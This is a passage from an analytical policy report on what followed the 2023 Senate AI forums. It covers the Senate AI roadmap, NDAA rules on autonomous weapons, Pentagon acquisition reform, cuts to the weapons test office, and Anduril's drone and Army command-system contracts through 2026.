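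Schumer had made the first and third points in his opening remarks, in nearly the same words, so they are poor evidence of what the participants concluded. The point about investment was new, and most people in the room probably agreed with it. But "consensus" overstates the agreement, since the group hardly debated the question and Biggs had spoken up on it. Schumer's list also left out testing, civil liberties and oversight of spending, although participants had raised all three in their written statements or in the room.

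The hosts then passed the work to the Senate's committees. According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, Rounds told reporters that the group had "five or six" bills in mind, but he would not name them. He thought the committees would be more willing to take up the ideas if the four hosts did not claim them first.

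## 2024 to 2026: what the Senate and the Pentagon did next

In May 2024 the AI Working Group published the Senate AI roadmap, which met some of Schimpf's requests and went against others. Over the next two years, Congress required more reports on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon set out to buy faster while cutting the office that oversees its weapons tests. Anduril won large contracts, but the military fielded far fewer cheap drones than it had planned.

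### The Senate AI roadmap and Schimpf's requests

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote that the forums had "helped inform" the roadmap, and it listed Schimpf as a participant and linked to his statement. It did not say which guest had inspired which recommendation. Several of the 21 people at the national security forum had asked for similar things, so the roadmap does not show whether Schimpf influenced it.

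The senators came closest to Schimpf on funding. They wanted any emergency money for AI to cover defense too, and their priorities included "secure and trustworthy algorithms for autonomy in DOD platforms". They also listed the Pentagon's project to connect all the services' sensors and weapons, a natural market for Lattice. But they named no sum for defense. The roadmap's target of at least $32 billion a year, which came from an earlier national commission, was for non-defense AI.

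They also supported faster procurement of AI and other software that had met the relevant testing standards. This fits Schimpf's assurance that he was not asking for unproven systems, though it is closer to Alexandr Wang's request for mandatory tests. The recommendation applied to the whole federal government and appeared in a chapter on uses such as health care and housing. It did not address the obstacles Schimpf had described to the House, such as the shortage of production money for successful prototypes.

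Schimpf had wanted rules based on how AI is used, which might place few requirements on image-recognition software in a warehouse and many on the same software in a missile. The senators noted that participants had proposed several ways to sort AI by risk, including by use, but encouraged committees to consider rules based on what a system can do. Such rules might require checks on a model that could help someone design a pathogen before anyone had chosen a use for it. The senators seem to have been thinking more about general commercial models than weapons, so they may have disagreed with Schimpf less than their wording suggests.

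The senators asked committees to assess whether Congress should write parts of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy into law or require notifications about such weapons. Schimpf had asked for neither. A law would stop a defense secretary from loosening the rules without Congress, but it would also make an outdated rule harder to fix.

Schimpf had asked for users, testers and industry to be included in making the rules. The senators encouraged broader consultation, with companies, unions and civil society groups, and wanted committees to consider federal employees' views on the AI that agencies buy. These recommendations could suit Matthew Biggs's union as well as Anduril.

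### New reports to Congress on autonomous weapons

The NDAA for fiscal 2024, which Congress passed in December 2023, requires the defense secretary to tell the defense committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The fiscal 2025 law added a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon may put part of the report in a classified annex, according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws.

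The fiscal 2026 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives the directive. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists what it must report: the reason, the weapon involved and how long the waiver should last. This keeps lawmakers informed but does not let them intervene in time. If the deputy secretary waived the review of a new drone on 1 March, the committees might first hear of it on 31 March, after the military had used the drone.

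These laws resemble the roadmap's suggestion, but there is no other sign of a connection, and the first of them came before the roadmap. The defense bill was also the obvious place for such rules. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, noted that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had happened there. The Institute for Law & AI said the main provisions of the fiscal 2026 law included a new Pentagon committee on the future of AI and a framework for assessing AI models.

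### Faster acquisition

Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025, took up the procurement problems that Schimpf had left out of his Senate statement. Wicker's bill, the FoRGED Act, aimed to cut regulation, bring in commercial companies, qualify new suppliers quickly, give program managers more control and let money move faster. He presented it at a January 2025 hearing, recorded in the committee's *Defense Innovation and Acquisition Reform* (2026). He said a typical purchase had to satisfy nearly 50 documentation requirements and get 50 outside approvals.

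Mike Rounds, one of the forums' four hosts, attended the hearing. The witnesses included Shyam Sankar of Palantir, who had been at the first forum, but nobody from Anduril. Sankar wanted the services to compete with one another, as they had when they developed rival ballistic missiles early in the Cold War. Anduril had given much the same account of that history in 2022. By 2025 the newer defense companies shared this argument, so it is hard to credit any one of them with Wicker's bill. In his opening statement, Wicker mentioned neither Anduril nor the forums.

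Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that Congress had already given the Pentagon several ways to buy quickly. He also said that many rules existed because of the Pentagon's past failures or "poor behavior from industry", and that cutting purchasing staff would probably slow contracting. Congress later included parts of the FoRGED Act in the defense law for fiscal 2026.

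Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced his own overhaul, the Acquisition Transformation Strategy, in November 2025. He replaced the officials who ran groups of programs with "portfolio acquisition executives" and declared that "speed to delivery is now our organizing principle". *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, Hegseth would accept more failed programs if troops were less likely to go without needed equipment. But operational risk also rises if a faulty weapon reaches a unit that depends on it.

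Schimpf had asked the House for officials who could run competitions and move resources to the winners. A portfolio executive could do that if Congress allows money to move between programs. But Wicker and the Pentagon's budget commissioners had also wanted more flexibility, so the similarity is weak evidence that Schimpf influenced Hegseth.

A year after the overhaul, the Senate Appropriations Committee still complained of "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies" in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It also wanted steady, predictable funding increases rather than one-time infusions, much as Lockheed's James Taiclet had told the House.

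### Cuts to the test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an independent office that checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. According to Scanlon, the office was back up to 45 positions by September 2025.

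The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that part of the drop came from programs that had finished testing, ended or merged with others. But the remaining staff said they had more programs to watch, often in fields they did not know well, and lacked expertise in electronic warfare.

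Oversight was especially thin for programs on a fast track that skips some of the usual acquisition steps. In February 2026 the office covered 15 of about 110 such programs, and its staff warned that the services could use the fast track to avoid legally required tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring oversight of these programs. It found a greater risk that flawed weapons would reach troops, but did not confirm that any had. That August, members of Congress called the cuts "costly and reckless" in a letter to Hegseth released by Senator Warren's office (2026).

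The Pentagon was also short of people to oversee its use of AI. The office responsible had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

Hegseth gave efficiency and savings as his reasons for cutting the test office, and didn't cite the forum or Anduril. The cuts still undermine Schimpf's case, because proving systems before fielding them and involving testers in the rules both require enough testers.

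### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

Hegseth began to revisit the Pentagon's limits on AI in January 2026 by ordering a policy that required vendors to allow "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) says the Pentagon then took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

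Schimpf's request to give industry a say does not settle a dispute like this. A drone maker can advise officials on a testing standard and leave the decision to them, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep its own limits, even on uses the government considered lawful.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as Senator Gallego's office quoted it. Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth a week later how he would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgment. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

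Commentators disagreed about how much the directive needed to change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions, because people often confuse semi-autonomous weapons with fully autonomous ones. CSIS proposed a larger change, which was to treat the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system. That wider definition might bring Anduril's Lattice under the rules if the software helped link a sensor to a missile.

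### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the next NDAA, which would write the directive's review process into law. Most of the draft's text on autonomous weapons came from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democrats, Coons and Reed (2026), and the committee's Republican majority accepted that text.

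The draft directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, but sets conditions. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon must record how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon must keep a central record of failures and near misses. These records would help investigators hold people accountable in the way Schimpf proposed. Some of these conditions affect design, so the draft goes further than his idea of regulating only use.

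The draft also makes the test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. Liang noted that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its directive and leaves it more discretion. In the summer of 2026, Liang considered the Senate version's final passage uncertain.

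The Senate's draft would do what the roadmap had asked committees to consider two years earlier. But Liang attributed the lawmakers' interest to unease over the Trump administration's changes to AI policy, and did not mention the forum or Anduril.

### Replicator and later drone purchases

Replicator, the drone initiative that Patrick Ryan had asked Schimpf about in 2023, was supposed to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems by August 2025. In June 2025, Hegseth told Congress that it had made "enormous strides" toward fielding thousands. The exact number fielded is classified, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that it appeared to be in the hundreds. The Congressional Research Service reached the same conclusion, according to Responsible Statecraft.

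T.S. Allen, Replicator's former director, said his team had helped supply hundreds of drones and suggested that thousands more were on contract (DefenseScoop, 2025). His account may explain how officials could call the program a success. But under the standard Schimpf had proposed to the House, drones count only once they reach a unit. Replicator missed its target, though it may also have changed how the Pentagon buys such systems, as its supporters argue.

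The Pentagon moved Replicator to a new group under Special Operations Command, The Washington Times reported in November 2025. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. A memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin operating by October 2027 and for officials to discuss its acquisition powers with Congress by the end of 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. A single command for drones might concentrate spending as Schimpf had wanted, but might also add another headquarters.

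The Drone Dominance Program, which buys small drones through repeated contests, comes closer to the bake-offs Schimpf described. Like Replicator, it has a large target. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that after the second round, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

### Anduril's drone wingman

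Anduril won a place in a much more expensive program on 17 June 2026, when the Air Force chose it and General Atomics to build the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets that Schimpf had used as an example in the House. Both companies had won prototype contracts in 2024. Before choosing them for production, the Air Force invited new bids from all five original competitors, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (Mehta and Marrow, 2026) reported that Anduril was also one of three companies still competing to supply the software that flies the aircraft.

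This is close to the model Schimpf had recommended. Two companies built prototypes, faced competition again and moved into production within about two years. But the Air Force still had to wait for Congress to appropriate money for fiscal 2027 before it could start the first production lot, according to the official in charge. That year began in October, and Senate appropriators were still working on the bill in November.

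The Air Force would not say how many aircraft it had ordered. Each should cost roughly $27.5 million, about a third as much as an F-35 fighter. At that price, the nearly $1 billion that the Air Force requested for procurement in fiscal 2027 would buy 36 at most. The service wants 500 by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Schimpf had mentioned one or two thousand in 2023. Even though these jets are cheaper than a piloted fighter, few commanders would be willing to lose them often at $27.5 million each.

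### The Army's command system and its problems

Anduril announced another large award on 5 October 2026, an Army contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years. The contract expands Next Generation Command and Control, a command system that uses Lattice to share data among soldiers, sensors and weapons. Anduril and Lockheed had spent nearly a year developing rival versions for the Army, which chose Anduril's in June as the common data layer.

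Anduril said that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command system, and that a common data layer would let other companies add their products. Taiclet had wanted the industry to agree on shared standards before the military bought competing systems. The Army instead held a contest and made Anduril's winning software the foundation. Other companies can connect to it, but Anduril gains a strong position if the Army later finds the software too expensive to replace.

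The system had problems before the award. Reuters reported in October 2025 that an internal Army memo had rated an early prototype "very high risk" because of security flaws, including weak control over who could see what. Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version. In a desert test in July 2026, some of the system's hardware performed so badly in the heat that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026) also reported that new drones in use at the test site were not connected to the system. Army leaders still called the test a success.

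These faults do not show that the Army chose the wrong system, and a desert exercise is a good place to find them. But the Army is now moving the system from experiments to a corps whose units may be thousands of miles apart, with unreliable communications. The Army has committed $162.8 million for the contract's first period, about 9 percent of the maximum, while it finds out how Lattice performs there.
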